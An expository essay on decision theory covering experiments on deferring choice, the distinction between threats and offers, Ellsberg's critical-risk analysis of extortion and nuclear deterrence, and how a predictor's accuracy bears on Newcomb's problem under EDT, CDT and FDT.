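When waiting was risky, everyone who could have learnt something by waiting stopped doing so, but 21% of those with nothing to learn still waited, down from 32%, a fall small enough to be chance. A similar pattern appeared when another 160 students imagined buying a $120 CD player, with an unexpected $90 repair bill either certain or possible. When holding the player overnight carried a $25 fee, 27% of those facing a certain bill still paid to wait, compared with 3% of those facing a possible one.

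Duncan and colleagues suggest that students who didn't know who would teach could tell themselves that enrolling would probably turn out well, while those who had learned the bad news still found enrolling and declining about equally good. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the choice was hypothetical, so nobody lost a real seat or $25. But if the explanation is right, people are most reluctant to commit when the options seem about equally good, even if they would learn nothing by waiting and waiting costs money.

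Some people may pay to have fewer options. In the master's thesis *Money. For nothing?*, Demaría offered 133 people either 3 or 17 gambles, worth €5.15 on average. Depending on their group, they could give up €0.15 to choose from a smaller menu, to have a gamble picked at random, or to take €5 and leave. The size of the menu had no significant effect on whether people paid to shrink it, but it did affect whether they paid to randomise or to leave. These results are weak because each comparison involved about 45 people and only three participants received any money.

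*On Attitudes to Choice* (Le Lec and Tarroux, 2020) provides stronger evidence that people dislike choosing. Subjects valued a menu less than the item they liked best from it. On the standard theory, the two should be worth the same, since a person with the menu can take that item. This finding doesn't show that preferences are incomplete, because a person with complete preferences could rationally pay to avoid choosing if they found it unpleasant.

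### What forcing does to people's answers

Most choice experiments require subjects to pick something. A subject who is undecided between two options may pick one the first time and the other the next, which looks inconsistent even though she never preferred either to the other. Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore wanted to know whether people choose more consistently when they are free not to choose.

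In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, students chose headphones from every menu of two or more models that could be made from a set of five. One group had to choose each time, and the other could select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one menu at random for each student, who made a final choice from it. A quarter of the students received the headphones they had chosen. A winner who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and £0.50 in the second. In the first, students could try the headphones before the final choice, so deferring might have been a sensible way to buy information. In the second, they learnt nothing new before the final choice, but they deferred about as often.

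After exclusions, the two experiments had 282 participants. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once. Of the participants who had to choose, 57% were fully consistent, compared with 71% of those who could defer. Fully consistent participants never reversed a choice between two models and never chose in a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Much of this gap may be an artefact, because someone who makes fewer choices has fewer chances to contradict herself. A person who deferred every time would count as perfectly consistent. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues calculated how often people choosing at random from the same menus would have been consistent, and subtracted that from the actual rate. This left 57% for the forced group and 61% for the unforced group. A further experiment, with lotteries instead of headphones, found no significant overall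 difference between forced and unforced subjects.

The evidence that forcing affects indecisive people is better. In the forced group, 70% of those who scored as decisive on a personality questionnaire were fully consistent, compared with 47% of those who scored as indecisive. Among people who could defer, the figures were 72% and 78%, though the indecisive again had more chance to avoid contradictions by deferring. People in the forced group also became more consistent as they went along. Excluding everyone's first five decisions shrank the gap between the groups from 14 percentage points to 8, so some early contradictions probably came from people who were still working out what they liked.

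*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) reports a second study, also with 282 participants, in which people could choose several items at once. Each participant saw 50 menus whose items were pairs of gift cards, and half of the participants could also avoid or delay choosing at a small expected cost. This design helps to separate indifference from indecision, because an indifferent person can tick both items and an undecided one can tick neither. Utility maximisation with complete preferences best explained the choices of 33% of participants, and models with incomplete preferences best explained those of 22%. None of the models fitted the remaining 45% or so well. In an earlier analysis of the same data, 13% of those who could defer were fully consistent, compared with 4% of those who couldn't. This time, correcting for the number of choices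 did not change the result, but the percentages represent only 17 and 5 people.

So forcing people to choose probably produces some inconsistent choices, mostly among those who would otherwise have hesitated. It is harder to say whether these people have incomplete preferences or merely weak ones. Someone with a slight, wavering preference for one pair of headphones would also contradict herself when forced, and might also want to put off choosing. For more than 80% of the people who deferred in the headphones experiments, a model with incomplete preferences fitted better than utility maximisation. But the version of utility maximisation in that comparison did not allow for deferring, so it counted each deferral as an error.

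Deferring was also cheap. In the second headphones experiment, each deferral cost about half a penny on average (£0.50 × 1/26 × 1/4), because the researchers drew only one menu per student and charged only the winners. A person with complete preferences might pay that to avoid having to think.

Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* addresses a related question, why people offered two options often choose a random mixture of them. He tested rival explanations and found that incomplete preferences accounted for only a small share of these choices. Most fitted a model in which people choose partly at random. This is a reason not to assume incomplete preferences whenever somebody hesitates, though it doesn't rule them out among people who defer.

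### From shoppers to rational agents

These experiments don't settle whether rational preferences must be complete. Someone who thinks they must be can say that the hesitant students were saving effort, or that they fell short of rationality, and that this is no more reason to drop the requirement than people's mistakes are a reason to revise arithmetic. Those who reject the requirement can say that it isn't irrational to be unable to rank two careers or two children, and that this would be true even if everyone could rank headphones.

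The experiments also involved small or imaginary stakes, and the participants could usually choose later. A victim who refuses to answer a kidnapper may not get a second chance. The closest experimental case is the course with one seat left, but the students knew they wouldn't really lose the seat. We therefore don't know how often indecision would lead people to refuse if the penalty were real and severe. Most of the puzzles about predictors avoid the problem of incomplete preferences, because their outcomes are sums of money, which people can rank easily.

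The findings weaken the inference from what a person does to what she prefers. If people sometimes refuse because they can't decide, an observer can't conclude from a refusal that refusing was what the person wanted most. A kidnapper may mistake an undecided victim's silence for defiance and punish her for it.

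## When to yield to a threat

A kidnapper who will punish silence makes a threat, and a shopkeeper who will hand over a camera for $300 makes an offer. Both say their actions depend on what the other person does. On the usual account, someone making a threat proposes to make the other person worse off if she refuses, while someone making an offer proposes to make her better off if she accepts. Applying this account requires a baseline against which to judge whether she is worse off.

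### Baselines

Nozick took up the question in "Coercion", also from 1969. He compared a proposal's effect on a person against a baseline, which is how things would have gone without the proposal. Kiener's encyclopedia entry on the later debate, *Coercion*, distinguishes two baselines in Nozick's account: what would normally be expected to happen, and what morality requires. The two usually give the same result. A highwayman who says "your money or your life" is threatening his victim by both standards, because people don't normally shoot travellers and doing so is wrong.

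Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on the baseline it is compared with, as in Nozick's best-known case. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs a disagreeable task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the morally required course of events, so on Nozick's account the proposal is a threat.

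The same rule can favour the expected baseline. A dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 announces that from now on the addict must also do something unpleasant for him. We may suppose that morality requires the dealer to supply no drugs at all. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement to getting no drugs, so the dealer's announcement is also a threat.

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, repeats an objection from Harry Frankfurt: if the baseline is what a person normally does, a shopkeeper who raises his prices is threatening his customers. If they can buy the same thing elsewhere, he has surely just made them a worse offer. Zimmerman also objects to the moral baseline. People think coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, but on a moral account, deciding whether a proposal is coercive requires first settling who has a right to what. Zimmerman prefers to say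 that an offer is coercive if the proposer is also preventing the other person from being in a better position. The slave owner's proposal can therefore be a coercive offer, because he is the one keeping the man enslaved.

Another approach defines the baseline as what the proposer would have done if he had thought that the other person did not respond to incentives. This definition relies on neither custom nor morality. Few people would blow up a stranger's car if they were sure it couldn't get them anything, so "pay me or I'll blow up your car" is a threat. A baker who thought a customer could never be induced to pay wouldn't give her free bread, so "pay me and I'll give you bread" is an offer. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to make threats less attractive, tentatively suggests a similar baseline, namely what a person would do if he were simply maximising his own utility.

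This test favours crueller people. Suppose a man finds a child drowning in a pond and demands $1,000 from her parents to pull her out. Under the test, he is extorting money if he would have saved her anyway, but making an offer if he would happily have watched her drown. Likewise, an extortionist who enjoys breaking glass can describe his demands as offers to abstain. Someone who wants their threats treated as offers therefore has a reason to become crueller.

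The test may be unsuitable for courts, but it shows whether the other party would have left the victim alone if he had expected to get nothing from her. She would want to know this when deciding what reputation to have.

Lawyers classify threats differently. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, uses "extortion" for a threat to do something impermissible and "blackmail" for a wrongful threat to do something permissible. A man may do nothing wrong by telling a woman that her husband is unfaithful, but he commits a crime if he demands $10,000 from the husband for keeping quiet. Berman asks how it can be wrong to threaten to do what one is free to do. Writers on decision theory mostly ignore this distinction and use either word for any demand backed by a threat.

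The slave has to compare the task with the beating, considering how bad each would be and how likely the owner is to keep his word. The comparison comes out the same whichever of these classifications applies, including whether he has received a threat or an offer.

### Ellsberg's game

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a reprint of a lecture Daniel Ellsberg gave in March 1959, describes a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can punish or accept. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* retells the lecture's opening example. In December 1958, a grey-haired woman handed a New York bank teller a note in which she claimed to have a glass of acid to throw in his face and two men with her in the bank, and told him to fill a bag with cash. He could see a glass of colourless liquid on the ledge and about ninety customers, and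 he gave her $3,420.

Casselman puts illustrative numbers on the damage to the victim:

| | Threatener accepts | Threatener punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | 0 | 100 |
| Comply | 20 | 20 |

If the teller thinks the woman will punish resistance with probability p, the expected damage from resisting is 100p. The damage from complying is 20, so he should comply if p is more than 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. The teller should therefore comply even if he thinks she probably won't throw the acid, for example if he puts the chance at one in four.

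The 0 and the 100 only set the scale. The 20 means that the teller would be indifferent between handing over the money for certain and taking a 20% chance of acid in the face. That percentage is his critical risk, so asking him how bad complying would be on this scale is asking for the same number. His critical risk could easily be much lower than 20%, since the money belonged to the bank. A threatener has to guess it, and Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art rather than a matter of logic.

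If complying would leave the victim worse off by d and the punishment would leave her worse off by h, the critical risk is d/h. Zimmerman imagines someone who says "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer." The critical risk is 99.5%, so the owner should pay only if she is nearly certain that the threat would be carried out. Zimmerman is unsure whether a person who paid would have been coerced, since paying saves her only $1. With "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together", d is greater than h for almost everybody, so paying would not be worthwhile even if the punishment were certain.

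The calculation should also include pride. If giving in to a bully is itself as bad for the blazer's owner as losing another $10, then complying is as bad for her as losing $209, and she should let him throw the ink.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used the same ratio to study nuclear war. A government that fears a nuclear attack can wait or strike first. Its critical risk is the probability of being attacked at which it would be indifferent between the two:

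critical risk = (no war − striking first) / (no war − being struck first)

Striking first corresponds to complying here, because it is a bad outcome accepted to avoid a worse one. If the Soviet Union's utilities are 0 for no war, −60 for striking first and −80 for being struck first, the critical risk is 60/80, or 75%. Suppose the United States then puts missiles in Europe that would do great damage in a surprise attack but that the Soviets could easily destroy on the ground. Being struck first becomes much worse for the Soviets, perhaps −240, while striking first is about as bad as before, so the critical risk falls to 60/240, or 25%. The missiles make a Soviet attack tempting at a lower level of suspicion. The numbers are only for illustration, but Ellsberg made this argument about such missiles. A bank robber wants the teller's critical risk to be low so that the teller hands over the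 money, but the United States did not want the Soviets to strike first.

### Extortionists who may not keep their word

In Casselman's table, complying brings a loss of 20 in both columns, so a victim who complies is sure to escape the harm. Real victims don't always have this assurance. Let p be the probability that the threatener inflicts the harm if the victim refuses, and s the probability that he inflicts it anyway if she complies.

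- Expected loss from refusing: p × h
- Expected loss from complying: d + s × h

She should comply if the first is greater than the second, which is when

h × (p − s) > d

She should comply if the harm, multiplied by how much refusal raises its probability, is greater than the demand. The critical risk is now d/h + s. The threatener's execution reliability now includes both how likely he is to punish a refusal and how likely he is to drop the threat when he gets what he wants.

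In the Extortionist, the case from Spencer and Wells, the demand is $10 and a new windshield costs $1,000. If payment is sure to keep the glass safe, the critical risk is 10/1,000, or 1%. The moviegoer should pay even if she is 95% sure that the man is bluffing. Other extortionists give different answers:

| Chance he smashes it if she refuses | Chance he smashes it if she pays | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from paying |
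|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $1,000 | $10 |
| 0.5% | 0% | $5 | $10 |
| 90% | 30% | $900 | $310 |
| 90% | 89.5% | $900 | $905 |

She should refuse the man in the second row because he is almost certainly bluffing. She should also refuse the man in the last row, who is far more dangerous, because he will smash the windshield almost regardless of what she does. The man in the third row is still well worth paying, even though he cheats nearly a third of the people who pay him.

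Using a single figure for an extortionist's reliability can easily lead to mistakes. If he keeps his word with probability r whether or not she pays, then p is r and s is 1 − r. She should pay if 2r − 1 is more than 1%, which means r must be more than 50.5%. If he keeps his word exactly half the time, she should not pay even a dollar, because he smashes half of the windshields whether or not their owners pay.

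A second extortionist can have the same effect. If two men each threaten to smash the same windshield, and each is sure to do it unless he gets $10, paying only one achieves nothing. Paying both costs $20, which is still much less than a new windshield, but with enough extortionists the total would be more than the price of a new one.

### Why "either way, I save $10" is a bad argument

The argument that the moviegoer should refuse because not paying dominates paying ignores all these probabilities. It relies on this table:

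| | Unbroken | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| Don't pay | $0 | −$1,000 |

Each entry in the bottom row is $10 better than the one above it, but Spencer and Wells say that one-boxers and two-boxers alike reject the argument, and they explain where it fails. Suppose the extortionist is reliable, and the victim refuses to pay and comes back to broken glass. According to the argument, if she had paid, she would have the same broken glass and $10 less. In fact, the glass would be whole. Comparing entries within a column makes sense only if she would stay in the same column whatever she did. With a reliable extortionist, she is choosing between paying and having whole glass (top left) and refusing and having broken glass (bottom right).

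The case is adapted from one by the philosopher James Joyce. Richard Jeffrey used nuclear disarmament as an example in 1965. A government might reason that disarming is better whether or not there is a war, and forget that disarming may affect whether there is one.

The moviegoer can still use a table if she picks states that her payment doesn't affect. What the extortionist is disposed to do is a good candidate:

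| | Smashes only if unpaid | Smashes regardless | Never smashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | −$1,010 | −$10 |
| Don't pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |

Now neither option is better in every column. Refusing saves $10 in the last two columns and loses $990 in the first. If her credence in the first column is g, paying is better when g × $1,000 is more than $10. This is the earlier rule again, because g is the difference that refusing makes to the probability of broken glass. For the man who smashes 90% of the windshields of those who refuse and 30% of those who pay, g is 60%. (If she also suspects that he might smash the glass only if she pays, she should subtract her credence in that from g.)

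The bad argument would be respectable if the man had already broken the glass, or decided to spare it, before she chose. Paying could not then change which column she was in, so not paying would causally dominate paying, just as two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing.

### Making a costly threat believable

So far we have taken the victim's credence that the threatener will punish her as given, but she may also consider whether he would have any reason to. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500. She demands $1,000, so Bob's critical risk is 10%. But if he refuses, pressing the button would gain Alice nothing and cost her $500. If she cares only about her money and will never meet Bob again, she won't press it. Bob can work this out, so he should refuse.

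*Extortion and trade negotiations* describes extortion as a sequence of moves and makes it part of the definition that carrying out a true threat leaves the threatener worse off than not carrying it out. In his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) observes that someone who makes a threat loses something when it fails, whereas someone who makes a promise loses something when it works.

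Ellsberg lists four ways for a threatener to make punishment plausible in spite of the cost.

A threatener can bind himself irrevocably. Slantchev's examples include setting weapons to fire automatically, delegating the decision to someone with fewer scruples, and burning the bridges behind an army so that it can't retreat. He works through a crisis in which each of two countries can escalate or not. A country gets 1 if it alone escalates and −1 if only the other does. Both get 0 if neither escalates and −5 if both do. When neither can commit itself, he expects each to escalate with probability 1/5, and each gets −0.2 on average. If one country can first make it impossible for itself to back down, and the other sees this, the other does better to give way and get −1 than to escalate and get −5. Losing the option to back down therefore raises the first country's payoff from −0.2 to 1. This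 works only if the other side knows about the commitment. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets build a doomsday machine but don't tell the Americans, so it creates danger without deterring an attack.

The threatener can put up a forfeit, which he loses if he backs down. Alice might give $600 to a friend, who will keep it if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. Backing down would then cost her $600 and pressing the button would cost her $500, so she would press it.

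A threatener can make the victim unsure whether it would be rational to carry out the threat. Perhaps Alice has a grudge against Bob, or stands to gain from his ruin in some way that he can't see. She doesn't have to convince him of this. If he thinks there is a 15% chance that she would benefit from pressing the button, that is above his critical risk and he should pay.

A threat can also be credible because the person making it appears to be irrational, or is irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. Someone who threatens to throw acid in front of ninety witnesses does not seem to be weighing the consequences carefully, which is a reason to take the threat seriously.

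These methods all raise the probability that the threatener punishes a refusal, but some may also raise the probability that he punishes compliance. Automatic weapons can go off by mistake, and a madman may throw the acid after he gets the money. If both probabilities rise equally, the victim has no more reason to comply than before. A threatener who relies on seeming mad enough to punish a refusal must therefore also seem sane enough to stop once he is paid.

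Since the probability of punishment only has to exceed the critical risk, a threatener can also threaten a chance of disaster, an idea that Schelling made famous as brinkmanship. Alice could replace her button with one that has a 15% chance of ruining Bob and costing her $500, and otherwise does nothing. If she is sure to press it when he refuses, his expected loss from refusing is $1,500, so he should still pay the $1,000. Her own expected cost of pressing falls from $500 to $75, so her threat is easier to believe.

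Victims can make threats as well. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob acquires a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Pressing her button now costs Alice $2,500 in total and Bob $11,000, which would put him in debt. His critical risk falls from 10% to about 9%, because resisting unsuccessfully has become worse. The button is useful to him only if it makes Alice less likely to carry out her threat, or to make it at all. Alice must also believe that Bob would spend $1,000 on revenge after losing everything, so he has the same credibility problem as she does.

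### Repetition and reputation

Many people feel strongly that one should not give in to extortion, even when the demand is small. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this may be because giving in encourages further threats. A victim who pays $10,000 may eventually lose much more if other people hear about it and make threats of their own.

This requires only an extra term in the calculation. Let F be the victim's expected future losses if she pays minus her expected future losses if she refuses. She should comply if

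h × (p − s) > d + F

Suppose the moviegoer parks in the same place every week. If she pays tonight, the extortionist will demand $10 on each of her next 50 visits, and she will pay each time. If she refuses, he may smash her windshield tonight but will then give up. Paying costs $510 in total, so the critical risk rises from 1% to 51%. If he would return on 120 future visits instead of 50, paying would cost $1,210, and she should refuse even if she is certain to lose the windshield.

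Repetition doesn't always favour refusing. If the extortionist will return every week whatever she does, and will smash the glass each time she refuses, then refusing once gains her nothing in the future, so F is zero. She should pay, park elsewhere or call the police. F could be negative if he would respond to a refusal by demanding more.

The threatener's reputation matters too. Alice had no reason to press the button in a single encounter, but she has a good one if pressing it would frighten later victims into paying her more than $500. Repetition can thus make a threat more credible and yielding more expensive. But people may also refuse to trade with a known extortionist, or join together to punish her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that a reputation for making threats is usually bad for the threatener, but says this is far from clear, and gives the mafia and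 school bullies as examples of people who may gain from one.

A victim can also deliberately make yielding worse for herself. She can announce publicly that she never pays, so that she loses face if she does. The United States' public policy of not paying ransoms to terrorists works partly in this way. Laws can also make yielding worse. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of passages from his book, includes his observation that a penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims if it is severe and certain enough. If there were a $1,000 fine for paying extortionists, the moviegoer would lose $1,010 by paying and at most $1,000 by refusing, so an extortionist who knew about the fine would have no reason to approach her.

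Schelling's word "certain" matters, because if she thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone will find out, the expected fine is $100 and the critical risk is just 11%. The extortionist may threaten her anyway if he hasn't heard of the law or doesn't believe that she will obey it. She will then lose either her windshield or an even larger sum, whereas without the law she could have paid him $10 and kept her windshield.

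None of this needs a new decision theory. Paying tonight causes the later demands, so CDT and EDT both count them against paying. But the argument favours refusal only when paying could lead to later demands. F is zero for a tourist who parks there once, on the last night of her holiday, and whom nobody will ever hear about. If the extortionist is reliable, then by this calculation she should pay the $10. The theories recommend different choices only if he chose her because he predicted that she would pay.

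## What a predictor's reliability means and how much it matters

Suppose an extortionist approaches only people he expects to pay, and nine out of ten of them do. He may be a good judge of character, or perhaps 90% of all people pay extortionists and he would have done just as well by approaching strangers at random. Likewise, the predictor in Newcomb's problem can be right 90% of the time without being able to tell one person from another.

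### Being right without being informative

If 90% of people take both boxes, a predictor that predicts "two boxes" for everyone is right 90% of the time. But it would have made the same prediction whatever the agent was like, so her choice is no evidence about what it predicted. The opaque box is always empty, and a follower of EDT who knows this takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had a predictor like this in mind when he first heard the problem. Stalnaker thought it obvious that almost everybody would take both boxes, so he saw no puzzle about how a predictor could be right 90% of the time. He later learned that fewer people take both boxes than he had assumed.

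*Newcomb's Many Problems* (Levi, 1975) proves that the probability of the act given the prediction and the probability of the prediction given the act can differ, so that one is 0.9 and the other is not. EDT uses the second, but "the predictor is right 90% of the time" most naturally describes the first, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) explains: of the people the predictor expects to take one box, 90% do.

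The two figures can be very far apart. Suppose 100,000 people have faced the boxes, with these results:

| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 9 | 9,999 |
| Took both boxes | 1 | 89,991 |

This predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever prediction it makes. But only 9 of the 10,008 one-boxers found the million, so one-boxers averaged about $899, while two-boxers averaged about $1,011. A follower of EDT who saw herself as a typical member of this population would take both boxes.

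Here, "predictive accuracy" means the probability that the predictor predicted an act, given that the agent performs it. It can differ between the two acts. A predictor who always predicts two-boxing is 100% accurate for two-boxers and 0% accurate for one-boxers.

### The accuracy at which EDT takes one box

Let R be the predictive accuracy, and suppose it is the same for both acts. Let M be the $1,000,000 and K the $1,000. The EDT values are:

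- One box: R × M
- Both boxes: (1 − R) × M + K

One-boxing has the higher value when (2R − 1) × M is more than K, which is when

R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, taking only the opaque box has the higher evidential expected value if the predictor's reliability is above 0.5005. A predictor who is right 5,006 times in 10,000 is therefore reliable enough. If the larger prize were only ten times the smaller one, the threshold would be 0.55.

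When accuracy differs between the acts, the agent compares the probability that the opaque box is full if she takes one box with the probability that it is full if she takes both. Under EDT, she should take one box when the first probability exceeds the second by more than K/M, or 0.001. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that if this difference is above zero, a large enough prize in the opaque box makes one-boxing the better act under EDT.

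Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were only 0.6. Neal disagrees, and some evidence supports him. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people a guaranteed $1 and a closed box containing $3 or nothing. They told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice and others that a random device had filled the box. They did not say how accurate the AI was, and in fact it made no predictions. In the AI groups, 41% to 45% of participants took only the closed box, compared with 15% to 26% in the other groups.

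In one of the experiments, participants in the AI groups estimated the predictor's accuracy at about 62% on average. With these prizes, EDT recommends taking one box only if the accuracy is above two-thirds. At 62% it recommends taking both, which has an expected value of $2.14, compared with $1.86 for taking one. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates. Individual estimates could differ a lot from the average, but it seems unlikely that most of the one-boxers were following EDT's calculation. Some may have been confused, since 15% took one box even when they thought the contents were random.

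The predictor's reliability doesn't affect what a follower of CDT chooses, because she values taking both boxes at K more than taking one, however likely the opaque box is to be full. If she is sure she will take both, a better predictor makes her expect less money, but it lowers the value of both acts by the same amount.

Some philosophers think one-boxing is plainly rational if the predictor is certain to be right, since the choice is then between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal theorist's reply that a one-boxer would still have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The reply is consistent, even though the agent in this case is certain that nobody leaves with $1,001,000.

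The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem only because two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing. When no option is dominant, as with the two boxes and the $10 fine, the agent's beliefs about the prediction can determine which act CDT recommends.

### Being unsure how accurate the predictor is

An agent will rarely know R exactly. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the predictor is 99% accurate and that it tosses a coin. Her probability that it foresaw her choice is then

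0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745

The EDT values are linear in R, so she can use this average as if it were the known accuracy. Taking one box is worth $745,000 to her, and taking both is worth $256,000.

Very little confidence in the predictor is enough to reach the threshold. If an agent is almost sure that the predictor is a fraud who tosses a coin, but gives a credence of 1/1,000 to its being infallible, her average estimate of its accuracy is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005, which is exactly the threshold. If her credence is any higher, she takes one box if she follows EDT. So telling a follower of EDT that such predictors probably don't exist doesn't help much.

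She can use a single average only if her choice is not evidence about how accurate the predictor is. Suppose she thinks that reflective people tend to take both boxes and are also harder to predict. If she takes one box, she will be 80% confident that the predictor is 99% accurate for people like her, and if she takes both, only 20% confident. In each case, she gives the remaining probability to the predictor being 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. She then needs a separate average accuracy for each act, 0.892 for taking one box and 0.598 for taking both. One-boxing still has a much higher expected payoff, $892,000 compared with $403,000, but with a smaller prize the two averages could give a different answer from the single one.

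### Whether the record applies to the person choosing

A predictor's record with other people may be irrelevant to an agent because of something she knows about herself. In Nozick's original story, the predictor has often been right about the agent's own past choices and about people like her, but later versions often leave these details out. Neal points out that if a predictor is right about 90% of people, an agent may reasonably suspect that she is in the other 10%. If it is right about 99.99%, she would find it much harder to believe that she is in the other 0.01%.

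Neal also shows how an ordinary person could build a predictor. The method is to sort people into groups, using facts such as their education or brain volume, and to find out how often members of each group take one box. Here is one of Neal's examples, with the prediction that a simple majority rule would give:

| | Share of population | Members who take one box | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 5% | Two boxes |
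| Group B | 20% | 55% | One box |

This predictor correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. (It could make the two figures equal, at 77%, by predicting one box for a random 14% of group A.) Suppose a woman doesn't know which group she is in. If she takes one box, she is probably in group B, and the box is 73% likely to be full, compared with 11% if she takes both. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

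But suppose she knows that she is in group B and how the predictor works. Then, before she decides, she is certain that the box is full. Her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, so according to EDT as well as CDT she should take the extra $1,000. If she knows that she is in group A, she is certain that the box is empty and should again take both boxes. The predictor's record is the same as before, but it no longer gives her a reason to take only one box.

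This undermines a story in Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), *The Philosopher's Paradox*, about a game show with an oracle called Cassandra who is right 99% of the time. A philosophy student takes both boxes, to her classmates' approval, and wins only $1,000. The story seems to make fun of her, but the only question Cassandra had asked her was whether she studied philosophy. Neal observes that the student could tell from her classmates' reactions what Cassandra must have predicted, so she already knew that the opaque box was empty and that she would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

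People usually know much less than this about how a predictor works, but a great deal about themselves. Neal calculated what they should then believe, on various assumptions, about a predictor with an overall accuracy of 70%. In one case, a woman who knew that she had a private trait shared by 20% of people should have put the accuracy at 56% for herself. In a more extreme case, she knew that she belonged to a small group and had firm expectations about how its members choose, and the accuracy was about 77% if she took one box and 29% if she took both. The opaque box would then be full with a probability of 77% if she took one box and 71% if she took both. With a million dollars at stake, even this small difference is enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

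### Genes, nationality, judgement and simulation

A predictor might base a prediction on a gene, a passport, an impression of the agent's character or a detailed simulation of her brain. The method usually doesn't matter for CDT, and for EDT it matters only because of what the agent knows about it, as with the groups above.

Simulation may be an exception. Neal argues that only a predictor who simulated people's thoughts could be almost perfectly accurate. Neal also argues that the simulated person would be conscious on a functionalist view of the mind, which identifies mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. A woman looking at the boxes then can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares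 only about what the real woman receives. Taking one box instead of two then gains $1,000,000 with probability 1/2 and loses $1,000 with probability 1/2, so CDT recommends one box. Someone might object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since her choice may affect the contents of the box.

The predictor's method matters much more in FDT, which has the agent suppose that her choice also fixes the output of the predictor's model of her. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that most predictors would have no such model. One predictor might only ask people where they are from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Another might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing that she will then find it hard to leave behind. Neither predictor runs anything like her decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend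 taking both boxes. MacAskill finds this odd, because the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction.

MacAskill also argues that FDT's recommendation must change abruptly. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take one box and also, by some blind process, causes money to be in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, because the link between the choice and the money is a mere correlation. Now suppose a person examines the gene, sees that its carrier will take one box, and puts the money in. FDT's supporters would presumably want to take one box in this case, because somebody has made a prediction. MacAskill then imagines a series of go-betweens who understand less and less of what they are doing. At some point in the series FDT's recommendation must switch from one box to two, and he thinks it very implausible that such a tiny difference could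 matter so much.

An abrupt change of verdict is not always a fault. EDT changes its verdict at an accuracy of 0.5005, where the two acts are worth the same, so it matters little which side of the line the agent is on. FDT's change is much stranger, because with a 99% accurate predictor, two-boxing is better by $1,000 on one side of the line and one-boxing is better by $979,000 on the other.

A defender of FDT can reply by making the theory more practical. On this version, the agent starts with whatever CDT recommends. She then looks for processes elsewhere in the world that match her own decision-making closely enough for her to make use of the match, and she departs from CDT only if she finds one. She would treat the four predictors as follows (the table assumes that she knows her nationality and what the predictor infers from it, but not whether she has the gene):

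| The predictor goes by | EDT | CDT | Practical FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gene | One box | Both | Both |
| Nationality | Both | Both | Both |
| Shrewd judgement | One box | Both | Usually both |
| Simulation | One box | Both, unless she may be the simulation | One box |

The defender welcomes the changes of verdict, because they occur where a usable match appears or disappears. The verdict can change again at the top of the range, because an agent clever enough to tell whether she was in the simulation would take one box inside it and both boxes outside. A Scot who takes one box because she thinks the predictor has modelled her reasoning is mistaken, and the Scots who take both boxes do best.

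This reply is more convincing if the agent also weighs each possible match by its probability. Let q be her credence that the predictor's process matches hers and will give the same output. One-boxing then gains M − K with probability q and loses K otherwise, so it is better when q is more than K/M. The value of one-boxing now rises smoothly with q, without the huge jump. But with the usual sums, q only has to be more than 1/1,000. An agent who follows this rule should take one box if she thinks there is even a slight chance that a shrewd judge of character has reproduced her reasoning, which makes "usually both" hard to defend.

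MacAskill would also ask what q is a probability of. He doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign where ours prints none, and omits it where ours prints one. It may be computing something different, or its makers may use the sign differently. The practical version of FDT counts the calculators as equivalent because a simple relabelling turns one's answers into the other's. This test settles the easy cases, but a hunch about someone's character has no obvious inputs and outputs to relabel.

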